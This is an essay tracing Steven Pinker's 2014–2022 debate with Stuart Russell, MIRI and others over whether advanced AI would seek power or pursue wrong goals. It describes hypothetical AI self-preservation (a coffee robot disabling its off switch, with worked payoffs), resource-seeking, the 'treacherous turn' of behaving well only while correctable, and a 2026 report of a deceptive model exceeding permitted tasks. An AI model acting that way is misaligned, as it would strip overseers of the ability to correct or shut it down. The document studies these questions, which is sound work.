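# Steven Pinker's dispute with AI-risk thinkers over orthogonality and existential threat, 2014–2022

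## What Pinker said about AI risk, and the ideas in dispute

Steven Pinker is a cognitive psychologist at Harvard who writes popular books on language, the mind and human progress. From 2014 to 2022 he argued, in essays, a book, podcasts and blog posts, that artificial intelligence (AI) is very unlikely to destroy or enslave humanity, and that people who fear this have misunderstood what intelligence is. Several of them answered him, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook; Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger; Émile Torres, a philosopher who then published as Phil Torres; and Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist.

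The dispute began in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen once machines surpass people in general intelligence. The entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking were publicly warning about AI around the same time.

### A sceptic who thinks machines can think

Pinker holds the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is information processing, which brains and other physical systems could both carry out. In this theory, beliefs are information, reasoning is computation, and wanting is a kind of feedback. A thermostat uses simple feedback when it compares a room's temperature with a set point and acts to close the gap, and human purposes work through far more elaborate control loops. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) concluded that a machine could in principle match and exceed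 the human mind, but he doubted that anyone would build one because it would never be profitable. He argued that the inventors of the car did not have to duplicate the horse, and that a device that predicts epidemics does not need to attract a mate.

So Pinker could not dismiss the danger by saying that machines will never really think. He had also worked on neural networks, the technology behind current AI. In the late 1980s and 1990s he, Gary Marcus, Alan Prince, Michael Ullman and others argued that a network that only associates features with features would struggle even with the past tense of a verb. He recalled that work in a podcast debate with Russell, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), and complained that the field had forgotten the issues.

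His public standing gave his opinion further weight. The World Science Festival lists him as a member of the US National Academy of Sciences and twice a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize. His 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* contains his longest treatment of AI risk. Bill Gates called it his new favourite book of all time in a review that Steven Pinker's website (2018) lists under January of that year. A month later, Pinker said on a *Wired* podcast that Musk would stop building self-driving cars if he were serious about the AI threat. According to Morris (2018) in *Fortune*, Musk replied on Twitter that humanity was in deep trouble if "even Pinker" could not tell a narrow AI, such as a car, from a general one.

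### Existential risk, orthogonality, convergence, alignment

An existential risk, which Pinker usually calls an "existential threat," is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A war that killed a hundred million people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt.

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in a 2012 paper and restated in *Superintelligence*, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a system could be brilliant at mathematics, engineering and persuasion and have no final goal except to calculate more digits of pi. The thesis is only about what is possible, so nobody can infer from it which goals engineers are likely to put into a machine.

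Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some of the means to reach them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early version in 2008, and Bostrom developed it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, explained the claim in a reply to Pinker and others, *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*. Its example is a system whose goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible. More computers yield more digits, so the system has a reason to turn all available resources into computers. It also has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal, because either would mean fewer digits. None of these steps requires hatred of people or a desire for power, and most would be the same if the goal were to cure a disease. The example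 assumes that the system's goal is to get as much as possible of one thing. MIRI acknowledged the objection that a goal might have a stopping point, and referred readers to Bostrom's book for the answer.

The value alignment problem is the difficulty of making the goal an AI system is built or trained to achieve match what people want. In one of Pinker's examples, a system whose goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town because its goal doesn't account for the people who live there. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker traced the worry to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who compared a learning machine to a djinn with no obligation to decide as its owners would.

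Together, these ideas make up the standard argument that AI is an existential risk. A very capable system will not be benevolent merely because it is capable, and its designers may fail to give it the objective they intended. A wrong objective, even a mundane one, can then give the system a reason to gather resources and resist correction. If it is capable enough to succeed, people will not be able to fix the mistake and try again.

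### Hume's separation of reason from goals

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume anticipated the orthogonality thesis when he called reason the slave of the passions. As Pinker explained to Russell in 2020, Hume meant that reasoning cannot specify the goals it serves, not that people should surrender to their impulses. Reasoning can establish what is true and which actions lead to which results, but not which results to pursue. For example, someone who knows that the last train leaves at eleven knows equally well how to catch it and how to miss it.

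Russell traced the idea to Aristotle, who observed that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, only about how. He added that much of twentieth-century technical thought rests on the same assumption. In their theory of rational choice, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern take an agent's preferences as given and require only that they be consistent. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A would pay a little each time to swap B for A, A for C, and C for B, and would end up with what it started with and less money. The theory rules out such circular preferences and sets a few other formal conditions, but none of them concerns what the agent wants, so a sadist can meet them as easily as a saint. Control engineers and statisticians likewise start from a cost or loss function without asking where it should come from.

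Pinker said that he and Russell probably agreed on the main point, that intelligence does not by definition imply particular goals. On morality, he added that once an agent's interests depend on how others treat it and it has to persuade them, it cannot do so by claiming that only its own interests count. Reasoning therefore pushes it towards a kind of golden rule. That would not be true of an agent that did not need anyone's cooperation.

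The two sides draw opposite conclusions from Hume. Pinker argues that a machine will not want to dominate people unless somebody gives it that goal. Bostrom and others reply that it will not care about people's safety either, unless somebody succeeds in making that one of its goals. MIRI welcomed Pinker's agreement with the orthogonality thesis and denied that it had ever been concerned about megalomaniac machines.

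### The texts, 2014 to 2022

Pinker's contributions started on Edge, a website where the editor John Brockman published essays by scientists and invited others to comment. In November 2014 the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier (2014) argued there, in *The Myth Of AI*, that AI is a useful set of techniques wrapped in a religious story about a superior being that is about to arrive. He thought the story does harm partly because it hides human work, such as the examples that translation software needs every day from millions of translators, who aren't paid for them. He also asked readers to imagine cheap, 3D-printed assassination drones. These would be equally deadly whether teenagers or an algorithm controlled them, so he thought society should worry about controlling the drones, not about the algorithm.

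Brockman asked for comments of up to 500 words and listed eighteen contributors, including Pinker and Russell. Pinker shared Lanier's scepticism about the danger but can hardly have shared his reasons, since Lanier was attacking the equation of minds with programs. Pinker complained that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and considered the goal extraneous to intelligence. He attributed the existence of despots and serial killers to the way natural selection shaped the brains of one species of primate.

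He reused that passage almost word for word in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, his answer to Edge's 2015 question about machines that think. He added that human-level AI was still 15 to 25 years away, "just as it always has been", and that the panic had more in common with the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium, than with the Manhattan Project. He expected roboticists to build in safeguards with the same common sense that goes into table saws and space heaters. He granted that a malevolent person might build an army of robots, but thought this would take a very improbable run of talent, loyal accomplices and luck.

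The 2015 essay also has a single sentence on the fear that a machine might pursue one of its goals so cleverly that it overrides the others. Pinker answered that this could happen only if AI arrived faster than people could design precautions, and that progress was slow.

By 2018 Pinker had a different answer. *Enlightenment Now* has a chapter titled "Existential Threats", and Popular Science published an adaptation of the book's case on AI that spring as *We're told to fear robots*. In it, Pinker called the accident scenarios self-refuting because they require two combinations he found absurd. People would have to be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The AI would have to be brilliant enough to transmute elements but too dim to understand what its makers meant. In his view, balancing conflicting goals and working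 out what a speaker intends are part of intelligence, so no engineer could forget to install them. This argument is more ambitious than the one from 2015, which depended on progress being slow, because if it works, it holds however fast AI advances.

In 2018 Pinker also added an attack on the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do the full range of human intellectual work, which he called "barely coherent". He thought people who fear AGI imagine intelligence as an elixir that solves any problem and that an agent can have in any quantity. He described it instead as a collection of gadgets, each with knowledge of some domain. He held that a mind has to gain this knowledge one domain at a time, by testing explanations against the world, and that faster computation does not remove the need for the tests. He made a similar argument, taken from the computer scientist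 Ramez Naam, against "foom", slang for an AI improving itself so fast that people cannot respond. An AI that designs a better chip in an instant still has to get it manufactured, which takes factories, energy and materials from all over the world.

This was at least a change of emphasis. In 2015 he had given human-level AI a date, though an elastic one, and had not objected to the concept. He may even have used the term AGI himself. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes his 2014 comment as "AGI dystopias", where MIRI's quotation has "AI dystopias". He never came to think that silicon could not do what brains do. In 2018 he repeated that it could in principle, but doubted that anyone would pursue the goal to the end, much as people still build houses out of wood rather than synthesise an exact substitute.

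He said this in an October 2018 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Steven Pinker* (2018). Earlier that year he had discussed the book on stage in Hollywood with the writer Sam Harris, who thinks AI is an obvious long-term danger. The recording is Harris's *Live with Steven Pinker*. According to an audience member's account, *Steven Pinker and Sam Harris at the Dolby Theatre*, the event took place on 14 March and AI was among the topics.

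In his conversation with Fridman, Pinker called both the takeover fear and the accident fear "incoherent". He answered Musk that the line between narrow and general AI makes no difference, because every engineered system trades several goals off against each other. Carmakers, for example, wanted speed but also fitted brakes. He said a system that pursued one goal and ignored everything else would be an example of "artificial stupidity". He conceded that people do build weapons to destroy, and he thought nuclear weapons a massive mistake. He also conceded that some engineers may behave irresponsibly, so the law has to hold them to account.

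In January 2019 Torres attacked the scholarship of *Enlightenment Now* in the magazine *Salon*. Pinker defended the chapter on existential threats in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), published on the biology blog Why Evolution Is True. *Tech Prophecy*, his essay for the collection *Possible Minds*, came out the same year. Much of it repeats the 2018 text, with a slightly softer line on general intelligence ("if that concept is even coherent"). Pinker added a theory of why engineers can be trusted. He argued that norms, laws and institutions are feedback systems in Wiener's sense, which made technology far safer over the twentieth century by responding to accident statistics. People who prophesy disaster, he wrote, do not take this safety culture into account.

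The debate with Russell followed on 15 June 2020. Pinker's last exchanges of the period were with Aaronson, on Aaronson's blog, about scaling, which means making AI models more capable by using more computation, data and parameters. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) described an email discussion in which Pinker was more struck by the blunders of the language model GPT-3, and Aaronson by its abilities. Steven Pinker's website (2022) lists that post under 27 June. A second round, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), appeared on 21 July.

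Pinker's oldest argument, that being smart is not the same as wanting something, barely changed. He made it in his 2014 comment and repeated it in his texts of 2015, 2018 and 2019. In 2022, readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a thread on a forum for AI safety researchers, were still quoting him on the "alpha-male lust for domination" and complaining that he showed no familiarity with instrumental convergence.

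Pinker's case comes to four claims:

1. Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. The two go together in humans because of how humans evolved, and a designed machine will have the goals that people give it.
2. The accident scenarios refute themselves, since a machine clever enough to carry them out would be clever enough to understand what people meant.
3. Engineers will make AI safe as they go, through testing, gradual deployment, and the norms and regulations that tamed earlier technologies.
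4. General intelligence is not a coherent target. There are many separate abilities, each with its own kind of knowledge, and no single quantity that a machine could have without limit.

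## Arguments from theory: would an intelligent machine seek power or pursue the wrong goal?

Pinker's argument about dominance starts from Hume's separation of goals and intelligence. If reasoning cannot supply a goal, a wish to dominate must come from somewhere else, and in humans it came from natural selection. Designers don't have to make an AI system compete for mates and scarce resources, so it need not have the same wish. In Popular Science, Pinker compared the fear of a takeover to worrying that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will one day swoop down and seize cattle. He thought an AI could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

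This is a good argument that a machine need not want power for its own sake. It leaves open whether a machine would want power as a means to another goal, just as a shopkeeper who doesn't love money still needs some to pay the rent.

MIRI made this reply in November 2014, arguing that taking over the world would be useful for almost any goal. It quoted its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that an AI need not hate you, but "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". MIRI also expected an advanced system to improve itself and protect its goals. It allowed that the system might let someone change those goals if it trusted them to do it well, but did not think a superhuman AI would trust people that much.

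Bostrom (2012) referred only to a wide range of goals. MIRI's version is stronger because it covers almost every goal and extends to taking over the world.

Russell answered Pinker by name in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*. He argued that a machine will try to preserve itself and acquire resources even if its designers don't give it those goals, because they are subgoals of whatever objective the designers do give it.

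### The robot that fetches coffee

Russell's usual example is a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee. He explained in Scientific American that the robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot earns 10 points for delivering the coffee and that there is a 20% chance someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. Disabling the switch makes delivery certain but takes effort, which deducts 1 point, leaving 10 − 1 = 9 points. A robot that maximises its expected points will therefore disable the switch, even though its calculation includes no fear of death or love of power.

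Suppose the designers deduct 3 points for disabling the switch. That option falls to 10 − 1 − 3 = 6 points, so the robot leaves the switch alone.

Russell is right that the incentive can appear without anyone putting it there, and Pinker is right that a designer can remove it. But the 3-point penalty is enough only because the chance of a switch-off and the value of the coffee are both low. If the chance of a switch-off rises to 50%, leaving the switch alone yields 5 points and disabling it yields 6, so the robot will disable it. If instead the coffee is worth 100 points, leaving the switch alone yields 80 and disabling it yields 96. The penalty also covers only the trick that the designers thought of. A robot that locks the kitchen door to keep people away from the switch, losing 1 point, still gets 9.

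Pinker attacked the survival argument in his 2020 debate with Russell, which the Future of Life Institute published. He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that nobody would buy a phone that whined like a child when its battery ran low. A bee dies when it stings because natural selection shaped it to protect the colony rather than itself.

These are good counterexamples to the claim that every intelligent system must preserve itself at all costs, which is how Pinker stated the argument. Russell's narrower claim is about a system that plans, can foresee someone switching it off, and still has something to achieve. A phone does not plan, so the claim does not apply to it. The bee is consistent with the claim, because an agent that values its life only as a means should give it up when the end requires that. The bee could still give Pinker some support,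 because if the pull towards survival depends on the goal, designers might choose goals that give a machine little reason to survive.

Yann LeCun, then directing AI research at Facebook, had made the designers' case more fully in a 2019 online exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He pointed out that the robot has no further reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. He also thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, and rather incompetent if they had no way to add new ones when a machine misbehaved. He compared Russell's warning to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people.

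LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that it stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, and that Facebook had given this objective to a system that reached billions of people. The example supports Russell because the engineers made the mistake, and LeCun because they corrected it, as he said they would. But the system they corrected could not foresee the correction or do anything to prevent it.

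Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, suggested that LeCun and Russell might tolerate different amounts of risk. LeCun seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance that people could fix the alignment problem, and Russell did not, given what was at stake.

Russell's remedy is a machine that knows it is uncertain what people want. The coffee example shows why this might work. Suppose people reach for the switch only when the coffee would do harm, so that a delivery in those 20% of cases is worth −10 points. If the robot knows this and leaves the switch alone, it expects 8 points, as before. If it disables the switch, it expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5. The robot leaves the switch alone without any extra penalty for disabling it, because the person at the switch has information that the robot lacks. Russell admitted that this design could also fail, for instance if a machine changed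 people's preferences instead of learning them.

### How many goals make power worth having?

The coffee robot is only one example, while MIRI's claim was about almost every goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They cited the debate between Pinker and Russell among the sources for the view that fears of power-seeking come from treating machines like people.

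Turner and colleagues worked with Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choice. The model has a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible, with later rewards usually counting for less. They defined the power of a state as, roughly, the most reward an agent could collect from that state onwards, averaged over many possible reward functions.

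For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average value of one random number. An agent that can stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two random numbers.

Turner and colleagues compared the different ways of assigning the same rewards to states. If an agent must settle in one of three states, one of them shutdown, and the rewards are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six, and in the other four an optimal agent avoids it. They proved that, under certain conditions on the environment, an action that keeps more options open is optimal for at least as many assignments as one that keeps fewer open.

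That answers the charge of anthropomorphism, since nothing in the model is human. But the answer is limited to perfectly optimal policies and doesn't cover the ones that actual systems learn, which Turner and colleagues left to future work.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) does not dispute the mathematics but distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will do so to the point of catastrophe. He gives the example that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds that power in Turner's sense is only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too.

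Thorstad also doubts that we can predict how a machine will behave by counting reward functions. An agent acts on the values it has. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would produce a criminal, but that does not show that decent people came close to being criminals. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions would now favour going to Dreamland. Either engineers could remove the danger with this silly trick, or the number of available states is a poor guide to what an agent will want.

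In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested a claim like MIRI's in another way. He imagined Sia, a superintelligent agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asked what she would probably do. In a single decision between any two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. In more complicated decisions, Gallow found that she leans towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices later.

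None of these is a bias towards survival or resources as such. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she is still alive. Playing opens up more choices, so she is more likely to play. If she only wants to bring you milk from the shop as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay her. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false", with some grains of truth. Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

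Gallow and Turner agree that agents have some tendency to keep their options open. They differ partly because Gallow lets his hypothetical agent, Sia, care about what she does as well as where she ends up. For example, a machine that values the act of calculating pi might not want to interrupt it to eliminate humanity.

Gallow's result is a serious problem for the claim that almost any goal makes a takeover worthwhile. It is a much smaller problem for Russell, whose argument needs only the goals that people will actually give to machines. Companies want systems that make money or develop drugs. Unlike fetching milk, which takes half an hour, such work can go on for years and always benefit from more resources. Because companies do not choose objectives at random, the count of reward functions in Turner's theorems cannot show how dangerous a commercial system would be.

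### Would a brilliant machine misread its instructions?

Pinker responded separately to the accident scenarios, in which a machine asked to make people happy puts them on intravenous dopamine drips, or one asked to make paper clips destroys the planet to do so. He argued that these scenarios are self-refuting because working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence. He remarked that a robot told to "Kill the light" would shoot it with a pistol only in a television comedy. On this view, a machine that made such mistakes would not be intelligent enough to be dangerous.

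This argument counters the worry about one kind of accident, in which the machine tries to do what its makers want but misunderstands them. Russell had another kind in mind, in which the machine understands its makers but pursues a different objective anyway. A con man often understands his victim's wishes better than the victim's friends do, but he does not share them. Similarly, people who learn that natural selection gave them a sex drive because sex produces children do not stop using contraception.

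Pinker's own premise seems to require this distinction. His argument about dominance works only if intelligence brings no goals with it, but his argument about accidents needs it to bring at least one, the goal of doing what people meant. The orthogonality thesis, which he accepts, therefore counts against his argument about accidents.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly argued that a program able to subvert human society would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell replied that the program might well be aware of the problems, but they would be "none of its concern" if its objective did not include them.

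Pinker could repair his argument by making a claim about how people will build machines instead of one about intelligence in general. If designers give a system the goal of following people's intentions, a better understanding of those intentions will make it safer. Thorstad defends something like this for language models. He thinks a badly specified goal is most dangerous when programmers have to write it as a simple formula, and he doubts that advanced systems will need to receive goals that way. He asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and mentioned saving lives and preventing suffering, which were not in the instruction.

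A chat reply is weak evidence of what a powerful system would do, but the model's reply did include considerations that nobody had listed for it, which the genie in the old story never takes into account. No definition of intelligence can settle whether training makes such considerations govern a system's actions as well as its answers, because that is an empirical question.

### One goal or many

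In their 2020 debate, Pinker granted Russell that a "super-optimizer" with a single goal would be a menace. But he repeated that such a system would be unintelligent, and thought no one would put it in charge of anything. Russell objected that Pinker was using "intelligent" to describe a machine that behaves as we would wish. On that definition, intelligent machines pose no danger, but nobody has explained how to build one.

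Russell called the contrast between one goal and many a "red herring". A system with several goals still has to choose when they conflict. If a ride-hailing app must trade the length of a journey against its price, it needs a rule for how many minutes are worth a dollar. With enough such rules it can rank all the possible outcomes, and for an optimiser that ranking is in effect a single goal. Russell thought the ranking would inevitably fail to match what people want. Even an objective with a thousand terms may leave out a million more that nobody thought to include. Lists of human values do not mention the colour of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if a machine made it orange with pink stripes.

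In 2014, Russell located the danger in "the ability to make high-quality decisions", where quality depends on a utility function that may not match human values (quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*). In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he added that when an objective leaves out some of the variables a system can affect, the system will often set those variables to extreme values.

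Pinker's example of the dam shows how this happens. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a storm sends 900 cubic metres of water per second into a reservoir for ten hours, and that a town downstream floods if the dam releases more than 600. The controller's only objective is to keep the reservoir at its normal level, so it releases all 900 and floods the town. It could have held back 300 cubic metres per second, which would have raised a lake of ten square kilometres by about a metre. But the objective penalises that rise and not the flood, so the controller may predict the flood exactly and still cause it. If 3,000 cubic metres per second came in, it would release 3,000, because under this objective even a centimetre's rise in the lake is worse than any amount of flooding.

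The engineers could add a heavy penalty for any release above 600. The controller would then let the lake rise, and the town would be safe. So Pinker is right that extra goals help, and Russell agreed that they reduce the risk. But the rising lake might flood a campsite on the shore, which the objective also leaves out.

Russell's "often" matters because an optimiser has no reason to change a variable that doesn't affect its objective. But a more capable system can affect more things and will find more uses for them, so a list that was good enough for a weak machine may not be good enough for a strong one.

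Pinker was not persuaded by examples like these. He said that the frightening stories all involve a system with one goal, and that AI funding was not going to optimisers with the power to kidnap people for cancer research. He distinguished a machine allowed to use any means to bring about the futures it ranks highest from tools that solve specific problems, and he expected people to build the tools. This is probably his best reply, since the dam controller can only open and close its gates. The reply depends on people continuing to prefer tools to agents with wide powers.

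Pinker also argued that if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee everything a machine might do, as Russell feared, it is also too complicated for a machine to outwit everybody without long, slow experiments. This is a reasonable objection to stories in which the machine's plans work flawlessly. It is less reassuring about smaller disasters, because a machine can do great harm without foreseeing everything.

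Russell did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either solve the problem or put strong restrictions on further development. But he thought they could do neither unless somebody described how AI might fail. Pinker acknowledged that he might have overestimated the common sense of AI researchers, and that perhaps someone did have to warn them against building a super-optimiser.

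## Evidence from the history of safety and from AI researchers' opinions

Pinker's confidence in engineers rests mostly on the record of earlier technologies. In "Tech Prophecy", he credited a safety culture that learned from accident statistics with cutting death rates from accidents in industry, homes and transport by more than 95%, and often by 99%, from their highs in the first half of the twentieth century. He made a similar case on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

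### Learning from accidents

The decline is real, and it shows that a society can make a dangerous technology much safer without giving it up. But the process Pinker describes depends on engineers learning from accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new machine kills somebody once in every 1,000 uses, and that after each death engineers find the cause and halve the rate. After five deaths the rate is 1 in 32,000, a fall of about 97%, which is the kind of improvement Pinker reports. Now suppose that the first failure kills everybody. The rate stays at 1 in 1,000 until that happens, and then nobody is left to reduce it. Accident statistics are therefore much better evidence of how well engineers learn from failures than of how safe a machine is before its first one.

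Häggström (2018), in *Science Magazine on existential risk*, credits a similar point to the physicist Max Tegmark, who argues that trial and error has served humanity well but is not enough when an error could be catastrophic. Torres (2018), in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, notes that people can only look back on a history in which they survived, so the absence of past extinctions is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

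Pinker could reply that AI will have many small accidents before it has a huge one. The small accidents would help people a great deal in preventing the huge one if both had the same causes. They would help less if a machine behaved well while people could correct it and badly once they couldn't, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn".

Pinker also relies on testing. In the debate that the Future of Life Institute published in 2020, Russell replied by citing the Pentium, a processor that still got some sums wrong after Intel had tested it on billions of them. The fault, which became public in 1994, came from a few missing entries in a table that the chip used for division. Two 64-bit numbers can form more than 10^38 pairs, so billions of tests cover almost none of them. An attempt to prove mathematically that the design was correct for every input would have exposed the error.

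This is a fair warning about testing, but Pinker could point out in support of his view that Intel replaced the faulty chips and chipmakers came to rely more on mathematical proofs. AI developers would find that remedy harder to copy, because nobody can specify what people want as exactly as an engineer can define division.

Russell had replied to the argument from safety culture in his 2019 article, writing that such a culture, when it works, consists of people pointing out how something could fail and finding ways to prevent it. If so, Pinker can't cite it as a reason to ignore people who do that for AI. Russell also remarked that our advanced culture of safety had produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and global warming. Chernobyl is a poor example, since the Soviet Union lacked the open channels of criticism that Pinker considers essential. Global warming is a better example. Scientists in open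 societies described the problem decades ago, but emissions continued because cutting them was expensive.

In "Tech Prophecy" Pinker made a second historical argument, about surveillance. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum told Pinker's graduate class not to work on speech recognition because governments would use it to spy on people. Pinker argued that differences in freedom of thought come almost entirely from norms and institutions. He wrote that governments jailed and executed dissenters when people still wrote with quills, and that today's most technologically advanced countries tend to be the freest. Democracies could put a camera in every bar and bedroom, he added, but they lack the will and their citizens would not accept it.

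That is a reasonable answer to Weizenbaum, who worried about what governments would do with a tool. It applies less well to a machine that pursues the wrong objective, because norms and laws work on people, who fear punishment and care what others think of them. Norms and laws could still govern the companies that build the machine, so the argument depends on whether those companies would notice a fault in time.

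### Y2K and the cost of false alarms

Pinker's main example of a false alarm is the Y2K bug, which he had been comparing to the fear of AI since 2015. Early programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, and computer scientists warned that old programs would fail on 1 January 2000 because they would read the year as 1900. In an essay for *The Globe and Mail* adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker recalled predictions that lifts would stop between floors, planes would fall from the sky and missiles would leave their silos. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs. He was in New Zealand, the first country to reach the new year, and nothing happened. The programmers took credit, but Pinker compared them to a man selling elephant repellent, since many countries and small businesses that had made no preparations also had no problems.

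Torres looked up Pinker's source, a short *New York Times* article with an accompanying video, and found it more balanced than Pinker's account, which omitted two points. The video's narrator cites the US Senate's final report on Y2K, which concluded that government and industry had averted a crisis, although they may have overspent by 30%. According to the article, lessons from the Y2K work also helped financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

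Torres did not address Pinker's best evidence, the places that did nothing about Y2K and came to no harm. Those places may have depended less on old mainframes, or used software that somebody else had already repaired. Even so, their experience suggests that a good part of the $100 billion was spent unnecessarily. The implication for AI is less clear, because Y2K was a known defect with a known date. A programmer could check a system for it by setting the clock forward, but nobody can run such a check on an AI model that doesn't exist yet.

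Pinker also argued that false alarms can do serious harm. He blamed the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on fears of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and he noted that the US government justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq by citing the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. He thought exotic dangers distract people from climate change and nuclear war, and that too many predictions of doom make people give up. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of those who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that people should therefore focus on looking after themselves and those they love.

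Torres answered that fear can also move people to act, and gave their own career as an example. Pinker's essay contains a better example, the ozone hole, which he lists among the global problems that the world has dealt with. Governments dealt with it because scientists raised an alarm. The missile gap and Iraq were disasters largely because governments responded by building weapons and starting a war, whereas most of the people Pinker was criticising wanted more research.

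Both sides used nuclear power as an example. Pinker cited it in 2020 to show the harm that exaggerated fear can do. Russell had argued in 2019 that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely curtailed the industry, and that people will not get the benefits of a technology if they fail to control its risks. They could both be right, because the accidents caused much of the fear, and the fear was out of proportion to the deaths, which were far fewer than those from burning coal.

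Russell took a different lesson from nuclear physics in *Of myths and moonshine*. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that an expert's confidence that something is impossible is a poor reason not to prepare for it, though it is only one case, and Pinker could cite many inventions that experts expected and nobody built.

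Scott Alexander argued for preparing early in *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work* (2015). He thought it very likely that people will eventually build machines far more capable than themselves, and that humanity's survival will then depend on those machines' goals. He believed useful work was possible this far in advance because researchers could already study problems such as a machine that seizes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task. He considered waiting unwise because of the treacherous turn, because AI might go from below human ability to far above it very quickly, and because hard research takes a long time. His argument directly challenged Pinker's reliance on slow progress that same year.

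### What AI companies were doing in 2026

Pinker expected companies to test AI before they released it, and sometimes they do. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI's decision to drop the release fits Pinker's prediction. But the tests also found a fault that, on his account, engineers would have been unlikely to build into a capable machine.

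A second case gives Pinker less support. Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The evaluation group METR reviewed that conclusion in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

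Pinker's argument holds only if safety improves along with capability, as it did with cars and aircraft. If METR is right, Anthropic's models were low-risk in mid-2026 mostly because they could not do enough damage, and that protection will shrink as they become more capable.

### Pinker's list of unworried experts

Pinker also appealed to the opinions of people who build AI. In Popular Science he wrote that the smart people who "aren't losing sleep" over a robot takeover include "most experts in artificial intelligence and most experts in human intelligence". In January 2019 he went further, calling the threat "completely hypothetical, and dismissed by most AI researchers", and pointed to a list of names and a survey in *Enlightenment Now*.

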